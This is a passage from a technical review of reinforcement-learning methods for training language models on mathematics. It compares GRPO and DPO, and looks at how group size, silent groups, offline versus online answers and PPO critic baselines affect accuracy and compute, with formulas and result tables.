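DPO's gradient is also the gradient of one right answer minus that of one wrong answer. Wu, Ma and colleagues further assume that the number of right and wrong answers affects only how precisely the trainer estimates the two averages. Groups of two answers should then work as well as groups of 16, provided the whole batch contains enough answers.

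The subtitle of *It Takes Two*, "Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO", is stronger than the paper's argument supports. The paper defines a loss as contrastive if its gradient raises the probability of some answers and lowers that of others, whatever the coefficients. Off-RL would also be contrastive by this definition, even though it scores each solution on its own. GRPO gives every right-wrong pair in a group the same weight, while DPO gives less weight to pairs that the policy already separates more than the reference model does. For a pair with one right and one wrong answer, the first step of both methods is in the same direction, but later steps can diverge.

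Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, also say that DPO shares GRPO's pair-wise direction, and they train agents with DPO because it takes less compute. Their method still samples a small set of attempts at each task, then pairs the highest-scoring attempt with the lowest.

### The control-variate argument

Wu, Ma and colleagues also offer a new explanation of why subtracting the wrong answers' gradient reduces noise. A *control variate* is a second noisy quantity that one subtracts from the first because the two tend to err in the same direction. For a right answer's gradient $s_+$ and a wrong answer's gradient $s_-$,

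$$\mathrm{Var}(s_+ - c\,s_-) = \mathrm{Var}(s_+) + c^2\,\mathrm{Var}(s_-) - 2c\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_+, s_-)$$

The variance of $s_+ - c\,s_-$ is smallest when $c = \mathrm{Cov}(s_+, s_-)/\mathrm{Var}(s_-)$. It then equals $(1-\rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(s_+)$, where ρ is the correlation between the two gradients, so a correlation of 0.8 would remove 64% of the variance. GRPO fixes $c$ at 1, so if the two gradients have equal variance, subtracting $s_-$ reduces the variance only when ρ is above 0.5.

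They expect a substantial correlation because the same model writes both answers to the same prompt, but they do not measure it. This is doubtful because the model samples its answers independently once the prompt is fixed, so the covariance between a right and a wrong one is zero and the subtraction adds variance. Any correlation must come from differences between prompts. The ordinary theory of baselines does not require a correlation. Under REINFORCE, the squared weight on an answer's gradient averages $p$, the success rate, and subtracting $p$ from every reward lowers that to $p(1-p)$. This older explanation can justify small groups just as well.

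### What groups of two optimise

A mixed pair gives the right answer an advantage of +1 and the wrong one −1, and a pair with equal marks gives no update. A right answer therefore receives its +1 only when its partner is wrong, which happens with probability $1-p$, and a wrong answer receives its −1 with probability $p$. Writing $x$ for the answer's own mark, 1 or 0, the expected advantage is

$$x - p \quad \text{in groups of two}, \qquad \frac{x-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} \quad \text{in very large groups}$$

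Groups of two thus lose the difficulty scaling. In a large group, a right answer has an expected advantage of 4.36 on a problem the policy solves 5% of the time and 1 on a problem it solves half the time. In groups of two, these advantages are 0.95 and 0.5.

In standard GRPO, group size therefore affects more than the noise. In Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by σ, the premise that group size affects only the noise holds almost exactly. The multiplier is $\sigma^2$, whose average over random groups is $p(1-p)(G-1)/G$, so a larger group scales every problem's expected update by the same factor.

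### Training with groups of two

Wu, Ma and colleagues trained three models on MATH, and two of them also on 7,500 problems from DAPO-Math. The table gives accuracy averaged over 32 attempts at each test problem, with results for groups of two before the slash and for groups of 16 after it.

| Model and training problems | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | Minerva Math | AIME 2025 | Olympiad-Bench | Average | Average before |
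|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 69.3 / 70.2 | 49.5 / 51.3 | 16.3 / 16.8 | 9.5 / 10.1 | 22.3 / 23.1 | 33.4 / 34.3 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 75.2 / 75.9 | 64.6 / 61.8 | 23.1 / 22.8 | 12.8 / 13.2 | 26.4 / 26.0 | 40.4 / 39.9 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH | 74.4 / 76.0 | 57.0 / 58.9 | 21.3 / 21.8 | 24.9 / 27.0 | 33.7 / 35.4 | 42.2 / 43.8 | 33.3 |
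| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DAPO-Math | 68.8 / 70.7 | 52.2 / 56.6 | 16.8 / 18.0 | 8.1 / 9.6 | 23.5 / 24.6 | 33.9 / 35.9 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-Math | 77.4 / 77.4 | 64.8 / 69.7 | 22.0 / 24.5 | 14.6 / 14.3 | 29.9 / 28.9 | 41.7 / 42.9 | 21.3 |

According to the paper's summary, groups of two kept 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16, with 12.5% of the sampled answers (150,000 instead of 1.2 million) and 21% of the training time. The 98.1% figure seems to combine average accuracy with the chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeds. For average accuracy alone, the table gives about 97%. Comparing final scores also makes groups of two look better, because the models could solve many of the problems before training. Groups of two produced about 94% of the improvement that groups of 16 did. The share was lowest for the DeepSeek model, at 85%, and slightly over 100% for the 7-billion-parameter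 model trained on MATH.

Training curves for the two group sizes also looked similar on geometry problems with pictures and on code generation. In a longer run on MATH, groups of two did better than groups of 16 and took less time, once the trainer replaced the pairs that gave no update.

All the models in the table made ten passes over their training problems, so groups of 16 produced eight times as many answers as groups of two. Each training step used 512 answers, either two for each of 256 problems or 16 for each of 32. The runs with groups of two therefore took an eighth as many steps, and Wu, Ma and colleagues raised their learning rate eightfold to compensate. The results show that a trainer can save seven eighths of the sampling with a small loss of accuracy. To find out which size makes better use of a given number of answers, one would have to stop the groups of 16 at 150,000 answers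 too. The learning rate and the split between problems and answers per problem also matter. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) compared ways to select problems and found that each of these settings can change which method looks better.

### Silent groups

The obvious objection to small groups is that many of them contain nothing to contrast. A *silent group*, one whose candidates all receive the same reward, gives no update. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, all $G$ answers are right with probability $p^G$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$, so

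$$P(\text{silent}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate | 2 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 20% | 68% | 17% | 3% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 66% | 44% |

The figures are the same for a success rate of 95% as for 5%.

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, using the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B. With groups of four answers, 59% of the problems would give no update. The share falls to 44% with eight answers, 32% with 16 and 17% with 64. Drawing groups of eight directly from the 64 recorded attempts at each problem gave 43%, close to the formula's 44%. Llama failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of the problems and succeeded in all 64 on another 7.2%. For these problems, no group drawn from the recorded attempts could contain both correct and incorrect answers.

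DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, deals with this by *dynamic sampling*. It generates more groups than it needs, discards those whose answers all get the same reward, and fills the batch with mixed groups. Without this filter, groups that contribute nothing take up places in the batch, and the number of useful answers varies from step to step.

When Bay and Yearick simulated training with one-parameter prompts, DAPO improved faster than GRPO or Dr. GRPO on the hardest quarter of the problems, but its extra sampling required generating 3.5 times as many answers. The share of groups that provide no training signal also rises as training succeeds, because the policy gets every answer right on more of the problems.

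The groups that do give a signal also misrepresent how often the policy succeeds. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time and the trainer samples eight answers, groups with no right answer drop out, and the average success rate in the rest is about 15%. Subtracting the group mean then gives a right answer an advantage of about 0.85 instead of 0.95. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a general result that group-relative advantages are too low on hard prompts and too high on easy ones. A pair with one right and one wrong answer always has a success rate of one half, so the right answer gets 0.5. Including the silent pairs restores the correct average over many pairs, but the trainer can't tell from a single pair whether the problem was hard.

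### The group-size law

Bay and Yearick also calculated how large a group must be for its average update to come close to that of a very large group. The update is proportional to σ, which depends on the observed success rate $\mu = k/G$ through $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. This function curves downwards, so random variation in μ lowers its average. The variance of μ is $p(1-p)/G$, and a second-order expansion gives the fraction of the large-group update that a group of size $G$ achieves:

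$$\varphi \approx 1 - \frac{1}{8\,G\,p(1-p)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad G \gtrsim \frac{1}{8\,\varepsilon\,p(1-p)}$$

for a shortfall of at most ε. The approximation is poor for small groups on very easy or very hard problems, where silence is common. By exact calculation, reaching 95% of the large-group update takes 11 answers at a success rate of 50%, 36 at 10% and 69 at 5%. A group of eight achieves 93% at a success rate of 50% but only 54% at 5%. For groups of two, the fraction is exactly $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, or 50% and 22%.

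The law gives the number of answers GRPO needs to weight problems the way its formula is meant to. That isn't necessarily the number that produces the best model, so the law is weaker support for large groups than it looks.

### The same number of answers

Comparing one pair with one group of 16 is misleading, because a trainer who samples only a pair can use the other 14 answers elsewhere. Suppose a trainer samples 16 answers to a problem with a success rate of 5%. One group of 16 contains both right and wrong answers with probability 1 − 0.44 = 0.56. Eight separate pairs include at least one mixed pair with probability 1 − 0.905⁸ = 0.55. Dividing the answers into pairs hardly affects the chance of a contrast, which depends almost entirely on whether any of the 16 answers is right.

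Pairs spread over several passes may even have an advantage, as Wu, Ma and colleagues point out. If training on other problems improves the policy in the meantime, later pairs are more likely than the first to include a correct answer. But in their comparison, each problem got 20 answers in the runs with pairs and 160 in the runs with groups of 16. Suppose the success rate on a problem stayed at 5% throughout. The probability that none of ten pairs would include both a correct and an incorrect answer is 0.37, whereas at least one of ten groups of 16 would almost certainly include both. The models trained on pairs may therefore have learned nothing directly from some of the hardest problems.

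Pairs also make a noisier estimate from the same answers. Take Dr. GRPO with leave-one-out baselines, so that group size does not change the objective. If random variation dominates the gradients and doesn't depend on whether an answer is right, the variance from $N$ answers to one prompt is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{N} \cdot \frac{G}{G-1}$$

The second factor is 2 for pairs, 1.33 for groups of four, 1.14 for groups of eight and 1.07 for groups of 16. It arises because the baseline for each answer is itself an estimate, which in a pair is based on a single answer. Eight pairs are about 1.9 times as noisy as one group of 16, but groups of four remove two thirds of the noise that estimating the baseline adds to pairs. A trainer can also take the eight pairs from eight different problems, which reduces the noise from the choice of problems.

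*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) compared group sizes on equal budgets. Each prompt received 1,024 sampled answers in total, divided into groups of between 4 and 128, so larger groups meant fewer groups. A group size of 64 was usually best, and the best size rose to 128 with larger budgets. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that two answers are enough. But 1,024 answers is an unusually large budget, more than six times what each problem received in Wu, Ma and colleagues' larger runs. With that many answers, a trainer can make precise updates and still make many of them.

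*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) kept the number of answers per step fixed and compared GRPO's gradient on mathematics problems with a much more precise estimate. With groups of 16, the gradient's direction was nearly as accurate as with the best group size, and the cosine similarities to the precise estimate differed by at most 0.02 at every batch size tested. This measures the quality of a single step, not the accuracy of the trained model.

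### Rare correct solutions

Average accuracy can hide a loss of variety. Suppose the policy solves the divisor problem half the time, nearly always with the exponent formula, but in 2% of attempts it succeeds by pairing each divisor with its partner. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often a group gives an update without containing any example of such a rare solution. If μ is the overall success rate and τ the probability of the rare solutions, the chance is

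$$(1-\tau)^G - (\mu-\tau)^G - (1-\mu)^G$$

The first term is the chance that no answer uses the rare method. The other two remove the groups that give no update because every answer uses the common method correctly or every answer is wrong. For the divisor problem, the result is 0.48 with two answers, 0.84 with eight, 0.52 with 32 and 0.08 with 128. Groups of the usual size are the most likely to reinforce the common method alone, because small groups often give no update and very large ones usually include the rare method. Since probabilities sum to one, reinforcing the common method can make the rare one less likely even as the success rate rises.

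Plyusov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with five different group sizes. The table shows average results on six mathematics tests, first the success rate of a single attempt and then the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds.

| Training | One attempt | At least one of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% |
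| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |

Increasing the group from two answers to 32 raised single-attempt accuracy by three points. Coverage, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, fell to its lowest at eight answers and then partly recovered, as the formula would suggest.

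F-GRPO multiplies every advantage in a group by $(1 - k/G)^\gamma$, where k is the number of right answers and G is the group size, so groups with many right answers count for less. Usually γ = 0.5. Setting γ = 1 gives the existing practice of multiplying by the fraction of wrong answers. With groups of eight, F-GRPO brought coverage back to the level of groups of 32. It also improved coverage in all nine combinations of three training methods and three models, by 3.9 points on average in mathematics.

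Much of that benefit may come from smaller updates. Plyusov and colleagues ran ordinary GRPO with the learning rate lowered to match the average reduction from their weights, and coverage was 69.2%. This accounts for about five of the six points that F-GRPO recovered. The good coverage with groups of two probably has a similar cause, since pairs that give no signal leave the policy closer to where it started. Losing rare alternative methods can't fully explain the drop in coverage, because coverage also fell in a maze task where each maze had only one correct path.

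### Right answers in the minority

*Beyond Sharpening* (Fan, 2026) looks at a different kind of rarity, where the right final answer appears less often than at least one wrong answer. Fan trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 150 steps of GRPO with groups of eight and divided its errors on MATH-500 into four parts.

| Source of error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Disappears when the model samples less randomly | 12.7% | 4.3% |
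| Disappears with a majority vote over 16 attempts | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Right answer appears, but the vote misses it | 15.6% | 16.8% |
| Right answer never appears in 16 attempts | 16.4% | 16.4% |

All the improvement came from the first two rows, where the policy more consistently gives an answer it already favoured. The rise in the third row is small, about six of the 500 problems, so the evidence that training didn't help there is stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

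Fan traces this to the objective. Let $q(a)$ be the probability that the policy ends with the final answer $a$, and let $a^*$ be the right one. Then

$$q(a^*) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(2q(a^*) - \sum_a q(a)^2\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a q(a)^2$$

The expression in brackets is the Brier score, a standard measure of how well probabilities predict an outcome. The last term is half the chance that two attempts end in the same answer, so it rises whenever the policy becomes more consistent, whether or not its answers are right. Suppose the policy cannot yet tell two kinds of problem apart, and the answer is A for 70% of them and B for the rest. Always answering A maximises its success rate, at 70%. The Brier score is highest when it answers A 70% of the time and B 30%. This lowers the success rate to 58% but keeps B available for when the policy learns to distinguish the two kinds.

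The identity is only a rearrangement, so it can't prove that GRPO suppresses minority answers. On a single problem, both parts are highest when the policy always gives the right answer. The two parts conflict when problems share parameters and the policy can't tell the problems apart. How often that happens in a large model is an empirical question.

The proposed remedy uses information that neither GRPO nor DPO takes from a group, namely how often each final answer occurs. Proper Scoring Policy Optimization, or PSPO, subtracts from each answer's reward the share $\hat{q}_i$ of the other candidates that gave the same final answer. After corrections for bias, the advantage is

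$$A_i = \frac{G}{G-1}(r_i - \bar{r}) - \frac{G}{G-2}(\hat{q}_i - \bar{q})$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $\bar{q}$ are group averages. For the original eight solutions to the divisor problem, the three right ones get +0.52. D and E, which both end in 6, get −0.43 each, while F, G and H, whose wrong answers all differ, get −0.24. A group of wrong answers can produce an update too, if some of them agree and others don't.

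This formula needs at least three candidates. In a pair, the two answers either match or differ, so $\hat{q}$ is the same for both and subtracting the average removes it. A pair can't show which of several wrong answers is common.

PSPO has so far worked only in simulation. In a setting where the policy was slow to learn the features that distinguish problems, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeded was 97.8% with PSPO and 86.6% with GRPO. PSPO's single-attempt accuracy was lower, at 72.3% against GRPO's 76.9%. Adding the consistency term back near the end of training raised PSPO's single-attempt accuracy to 75.4% and kept most of the gain in 16-attempt success.

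### Adding pair-wise terms to GRPO

Yari and Koto (2026), in *AMIR-GRPO*, make a complaint that reverses Song's. Eight answers allow up to 28 comparisons, and they argue that GRPO discards this information when it reduces the group to eight advantages. They add a DPO loss on pairs from the same group to the GRPO objective:

$$J = J_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda \cdot \text{average of } \log \sigma(z_{ij})$$

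Here $z_{ij}$ is DPO's margin with log-probabilities averaged over length. The average covers all pairs whose rewards differ by more than a set amount. The program adjusts λ during training so that neither part dominates.

Yari and Koto trained three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K with groups of eight. On GSM8K itself, single-attempt accuracy changed by 0.2 points or less. On six other tests it rose for every model, by 0.2 to 5.6 points, with the largest gains on AMC 2023 and LiveMathBench.

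If the reward only marked answers right or wrong, the extra pairs would add no information, though the added loss would give more weight to pairs that the policy has in the wrong order. But the reward in this experiment also depends on format and on how well the model's stated confidence matches the result. Two wrong answers can therefore form a pair, in which the less confident one is preferred. The gains could come from the different weights, these finer distinctions or a larger total update, and no run in the experiment separates these possible causes.

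### When a larger group is worth its cost

Enlarging a moderate-sized group usually improves accuracy only slightly. *C-GRPO* (2026) trained models on GSM8K that differed only in group size, and their accuracy was 52.8% with groups of eight, 54.2% with 16, 54.8% with 32 and 55.3% with 128. The standard error of a single run was about four points, so even the difference between eight and 128 could be due to chance. In *Search-E1* (2026), which trains a model to use a search engine, reducing the group from five to three lowered the score by 0.9 points, while increasing it to eight raised the score by 0.1 points and used 46% more compute. The offline gains from Leng and colleagues' group losses also levelled off after about eight answers.

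*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) found more room for improvement on harder material. It compared groups of 16 answers with groups of 64, or 128 for the smallest model, over the same number of training steps. The larger groups raised average accuracy on seven mathematics tests by 2.7 points for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 2.5 for 4 billion, 0.1 for 8 billion and 3.6 for 14 billion. They also required four to eight times as many answers. Training with smaller groups could have used those extra answers for more problems or more steps.

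The success rate on the training problems is the best guide to choosing a group size. When the rate is near one half, a few answers per problem nearly always include both a correct and an incorrect one, and more answers mostly reduce noise that a bigger batch would also reduce. Problems that the policy rarely solves need many attempts, which can come in one large group or in small groups over several passes. One large group is better if training uses each problem only once, or if the developer wants the extra weight that GRPO gives to hard problems.

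Methods that use information beyond the marks, such as PSPO and NTHR, need larger groups for a different reason. Two solutions give them very little to compare.

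## Grouping compared with fresh sampling

The group-size experiments compare GRPO runs with each other, so every run learned from fresh answers. The more familiar comparison is between GRPO and ordinary DPO, which differ in more than group size. Ordinary DPO uses stored pairs, usually labelled by people or a language model, while GRPO for mathematics uses fresh answers that a program marks. GRPO also trains on all the answers in a group of eight or more, instead of on two. DPO restrains the policy by tying it to the reference model through β, while GRPO clips changes in each token's probability since sampling. If GRPO scores higher, any of these differences could be the reason.

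### Offline, semi-online and online DPO

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how fresh the answers DPO trained on were and compared the results with GRPO. All their runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A separate copy of the policy, called the generator, wrote the answers. After every $s$ updates, the trainer copied the policy's current weights into the generator. DPO is online when $s = 1$, offline when the generator keeps its starting weights throughout, and *semi-online* in between.

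Mathematics training used about 261,000 competition problems from the NuminaMath collection whose final answers a program could check. DPO trained on one right and one wrong answer per problem, picked at random, and GRPO trained on all eight answers. Training on open instructions used 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. A reward model scored the answers, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. The table gives accuracy on three mathematics tests and scores on two chat tests judged by GPT-4o. The mathematics and chat columns come from separate training runs.

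| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC 2023 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% | 32.0% | 27.8% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% | 39.4% | 38.2% |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | – | – | 58.5% | 49.8% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% | 62.8% | 50.4% |
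| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% | 59.1% | 54.3% |

Switching from offline to online DPO added 3 to 5 points in mathematics and 12 to 23 in chat. Online DPO and GRPO scored within a point of each other on every mathematics test. In chat, each led on one test, though online DPO led on both with an older GPT-4 model as the judge.

In the mathematics runs, offline DPO kept the original reference model, while the semi-online and online runs replaced it whenever they refreshed the generator. Part of the gain could therefore come from updating the reference model rather than from fresher answers. The chat runs all kept the original reference model, and the gap between offline and online was even larger, so fresh answers evidently help by themselves, at least in chat.

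The moving reference model also makes it less surprising that DPO tied with GRPO. When the trainer updates the reference model after every step, each DPO step is like the first step of a new run, and that first step follows the same contrast between right and wrong answers as GRPO. Lanchantin and colleagues define GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, so it multiplies that contrast by $\sigma^2$. Apart from GRPO's small KL penalty, the two methods differed only in how noisy the contrast was and how much weight each problem got.

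Using more of the sampled answers made little difference. Lanchantin and colleagues tried the All-Pairs loss online and saw no substantial change from a single random pair, and adding the GRPO loss to it didn't help either. GRPO scored 55.7% on MATH-500 with four answers per problem, 58.1% with eight and 57.6% with twelve. A positive-likelihood term didn't help. They attribute this to the right answers' log-probabilities having barely fallen without it, which fits the milder collapse Leng and colleagues saw in their online runs.

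### Pair or group, offline or online

The table below shows these results alongside earlier ones. The Llama figures are the MATH-500 scores above. The OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-4B figures are Leng and colleagues' mathematics averages, and the Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B figures are Wu, Ma and colleagues' averages for GRPO with two and with 16 candidates. Only figures for the same model are comparable.

| | Offline | Online |
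|---|---|---|
| One pair | Llama: 53.7%; OLMo: 46.5% | Llama: 58.7%; Qwen3: 45.7%; Qwen2.5: 33.4% |
| Group | OLMo: 51.1–52.6% | Llama: 58.1%; Qwen3: 46.6–47.6%; Qwen2.5: 34.3% |

In online training, using a group instead of one pair changed the score by between −0.6 and +1.9 points. Liu, Sun and colleagues' online runs fit this pattern, since DPO beat GRPO by 1.5 points on GSM8K and trailed it by 1.3 on MATH-500. In offline training on OLMo, a group added 4.6 to 6.1 points. This may be because an online run with one pair per problem gets a different pair the next time it reaches the problem, while an offline run that stores only one pair never uses the other answers. But the offline answers also came from 16 other models, and picking a better pair achieved most of the gain.

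No model appears in all four cells. Llama has no group-wise offline run and OLMo has no online runs, so these experiments can't show whether the gains from grouping and from fresh answers add up or overlap.

### Errors that stored answers miss

The theoretical case for fresh answers rests on *coverage*, meaning how well the training data represent the answers a policy might give. Raheja and Pochhi define it by comparing a policy π with the distribution μ that produced the data:

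$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right] \le C$$

*Global* coverage requires this for every policy, and *partial* coverage only for the best one. Suppose the stored answers to the divisor problem come from a policy that is right 37.5% of the time, makes a familiar mistake 62% of the time and makes some other mistake 0.5% of the time. Treat each kind as a single answer. For the best policy, which is always right, the ratio is 1/0.375, or 2.7, so partial coverage holds with $C = 2.7$. For a policy that always makes the rare mistake, the ratio is 1/0.005, or 200, so global coverage needs $C = 200$. A set of eight stored answers would include the rare mistake only 4% of the time.

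DPO's guarantee needs the global condition because its loss does not stop the policy from drifting towards answers outside the data. In the earlier example, where 24 is preferred to 6, training raised the combined probability of all other answers from 40% to 75% while the loss fell. Further training on the stored pair would not reveal the problem, because the pair contains only 24 and 6. Eight fresh answers from the policy would include about six of these other answers, the checker would mark them wrong, and the next update would make them less likely.

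A stored group has the same weakness as a stored pair, though it covers more of the old policy's mistakes because it contains more answers. The theorem is a worst-case guarantee and cannot be used to predict how quickly stored answers become a problem. The semi-online runs give a rough idea. In mathematics, answers up to 100 updates old did as well as new ones. In chat, Lanchantin and colleagues found $s = 100$ too unstable, but one pass through their 1,000 prompts took only about 32 updates, and some training settings differed.

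If the policy never solves a problem, none of its fresh answers shows how to solve it, but a stored solution from a stronger model can. Hybrid methods try to combine the benefits of stored and fresh answers. Raheja and Pochhi describe HyPO, a hybrid method that applies the DPO loss to stored pairs and uses fresh answers only to estimate the KL divergence from the reference model. The fresh answers need no labels because they are used only to detect and limit drift.

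### What FPA saves

FPA learns from stored answers and scores each one separately, so it uses neither fresh samples nor a group baseline. Oh and colleagues compared it with online training on Qwen3-4B-Base, using the same MATH training problems and two Nvidia H200 processors for each method. FPA reached 73% on MATH-500 in about three hours (roughly 6 GPU-hours), including one hour to generate the answers. DAPO, the GRPO variant that replaces groups whose answers all get the same score, took about 17 hours (roughly 34 GPU-hours) to reach similar accuracy. They also plot GRPO's progress and describe FPA as competitive with it at a fraction of the compute, but DAPO's is the only online training time they state.

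On the same stored answers, DPO finished at 69.4% on MATH-500 and FPA at 74.5%. Replacing DPO with a better offline loss therefore helped this model about as much as fresh answers helped Llama. FPA reached DAPO's level at that point in training without groups or fresh samples.

The sixfold saving probably depends on the settings. Oh and colleagues searched over learning rates for the offline methods and trained FPA on this model at 5 × 10⁻⁶, but they list only 1 × 10⁻⁶ for GRPO and DAPO. Using the lower rate for Off-RL, an offline method, reduced its average over seven tests from 46.3% to 43.8%. Online training might have been faster at a higher rate, or it might have collapsed. The comparison also measures the time to reach a given accuracy, so it doesn't show which method would be ahead after a much longer run. However, FPA lets a trainer reuse stored answers. Trying five values of its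 λ takes five training runs but only one hour of generation, while every new DAPO run has to sample its answers again.

### GRPO on answers from another policy

Lanchantin and colleagues ran GRPO only online because they saw no clear theoretical basis for using it on older answers. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers one. A method is *off-policy* if it can learn from answers that a different policy produced. The paper derives the update with a group-mean baseline and assumes nothing about where the answers came from.

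One can see how this is possible from the equation behind DPO. For each answer in a group, define

$$u_i = r_i - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

Under the best policy, every answer to a prompt has the same value of $u$, namely $\beta \log Z(x)$. This is true of any answer, whichever model wrote it. A trainer can therefore take a stored group and minimise the spread of these values, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i (u_i - \bar{u})^2$. With $s_i$ again standing for the gradient of answer $i$'s log-probability, gradient descent then moves the parameters along

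$$\beta \sum_i (u_i - \bar{u})\, s_i$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so $u_i = r_i$ and the step is proportional to $\sum_i (r_i - \bar{r})\, s_i$, which is Dr. GRPO's update.

The two updates start to differ as training continues on the same answers. In the formula above, the log-ratio reduces the push as the policy moves. With β = 0.1, the push stops once a right answer's log-ratio is 10 higher than a wrong one's. GRPO's advantages never change, so it would keep pushing at full strength without some other restraint. This need for restraint agrees with the first of two principles Yao and colleagues draw from their analysis, which is to regularise the updates. The second is to shape the data actively, for example by giving some answers more weight.

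The probability ratio that GRPO clips does not appear in the derivation, although people usually interpret it as a correction for answers sampled from an older policy. Clipping may therefore matter mostly because it limits how far the policy moves.

None of this removes the coverage problem. Equalising $u$ over eight stored answers puts no constraint on a ninth that isn't among them.

### A learned baseline in place of a group

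If groups help by putting each answer in context, another source of context might work as well. PPO takes its baseline from a second model, the *critic*, and needs only one answer per problem. *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, a November 2026 study from Scale AI and Carnegie Mellon University, compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Both methods used the same training objective apart from the advantages, and the same number of answers per update. GRPO usually took 16 answers to each problem, while PPO took one answer per problem and so covered more problems.

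Besides using the critic as a baseline, PPO can use it for *bootstrapping*, which replaces part of the final reward with the critic's predictions at later tokens. This reduces noise but introduces the critic's errors. The study tried three levels of bootstrapping, which gave the actual final reward a weight of about 0.00005, 0.14 or 0.51 at the first token of a long answer.

For mathematics, the table shows Qwen2.5-3B's average accuracy on five tests after training on 10,000 problems with three random seeds. For terminal tasks, in which Qwen3.5-4B used a command line for up to 64 turns, the table shows the model's average score on two tests from a single training run at each setting.

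| Task and answers per update | GRPO | PPO, heavy bootstrapping | PPO, medium | PPO, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3% | 42.4% | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| Mathematics, 16 | 43.3% | 44.7% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| Mathematics, 64 | 44.9% | 45.9% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Mathematics, 256 | 46.5% | 46.0% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
| Mathematics, 1,024 | 48.3% | 46.3% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1% | 46.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |
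| Terminal, 128 | 29.1% | – | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| Terminal, 512 | 32.9% | – | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| Terminal, 2,048 | 38.9% | – | 39.1% | 38.5% |

PPO's learned baseline worked better than GRPO's group baseline when batches were small, but the group baseline caught up when they were large. GRPO clearly overtook only the version of PPO that relied most on its critic. Part of GRPO's deficit at the smallest batch sizes comes from its small groups, since a batch of four answers had only two candidates per group.

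*To Critic Or Not To Critic* explains the crossover by noise and bias. A critic reduces noise, and so does a larger batch, but a larger batch does not remove the critic's bias. The expected cosine similarity between an update from $B$ answers and the true gradient is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

where $c$ measures how well the method's average update points in the true direction, and ν is its noise relative to the size of that update. Take a group baseline with $c = 1$ and ν = 4,000, and a critic with $c = 0.9$ and ν = 1,500. With 100 answers the similarities are 0.16 and 0.23, so the critic is better. With 100,000 they are 0.98 and 0.89, and the two methods are equal at about 9,000. The formula predicted measured similarities well on two simulated control tasks, but the study did not test it on language models. On those tasks, longer episodes increased the noise. In one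 of them, balancing a pendulum, GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO with four attempts per update when an episode had five actions, but needed 65,536 when it had 200.

Compute use followed a similar pattern. On the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 answers per update scored slightly higher than GRPO with 512, and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours compared with GRPO's 342. Training the critic beforehand took about 50 more GPU-hours, but all the PPO runs shared that critic. With 2,048 answers per update, GRPO matched PPO while using 18% to 29% less compute.

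The critics also saw information hidden from the policy, such as the reference solution. This hardly mattered in mathematics, where removing it from the critic changed average accuracy by at most 0.3 points. On the control tasks, a version of PPO that used the critic only as a baseline, with no bootstrapping, performed almost the same as the lightly bootstrapped version. So a prediction about a problem can give an answer its context without other answers to that problem. A group of answers provides that context more simply, and often with less compute when batches are large.

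### What a clean experiment would hold fixed

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* also shows how to set up the missing comparison between grouping and freshness. Every run would start from the same model, use the same problems and checker, and sample eight answers on each visit to a problem. The runs would differ in whether the loss uses one random right-wrong pair or all the pairs, and in whether the generator gets new weights after every update, every 100 updates or never. All-Pairs suits the group-wise loss better than GRPO because it has the same expected gradient as a random pair. A further run with GRPO in place of All-Pairs would show the effect of weighting problems differently.

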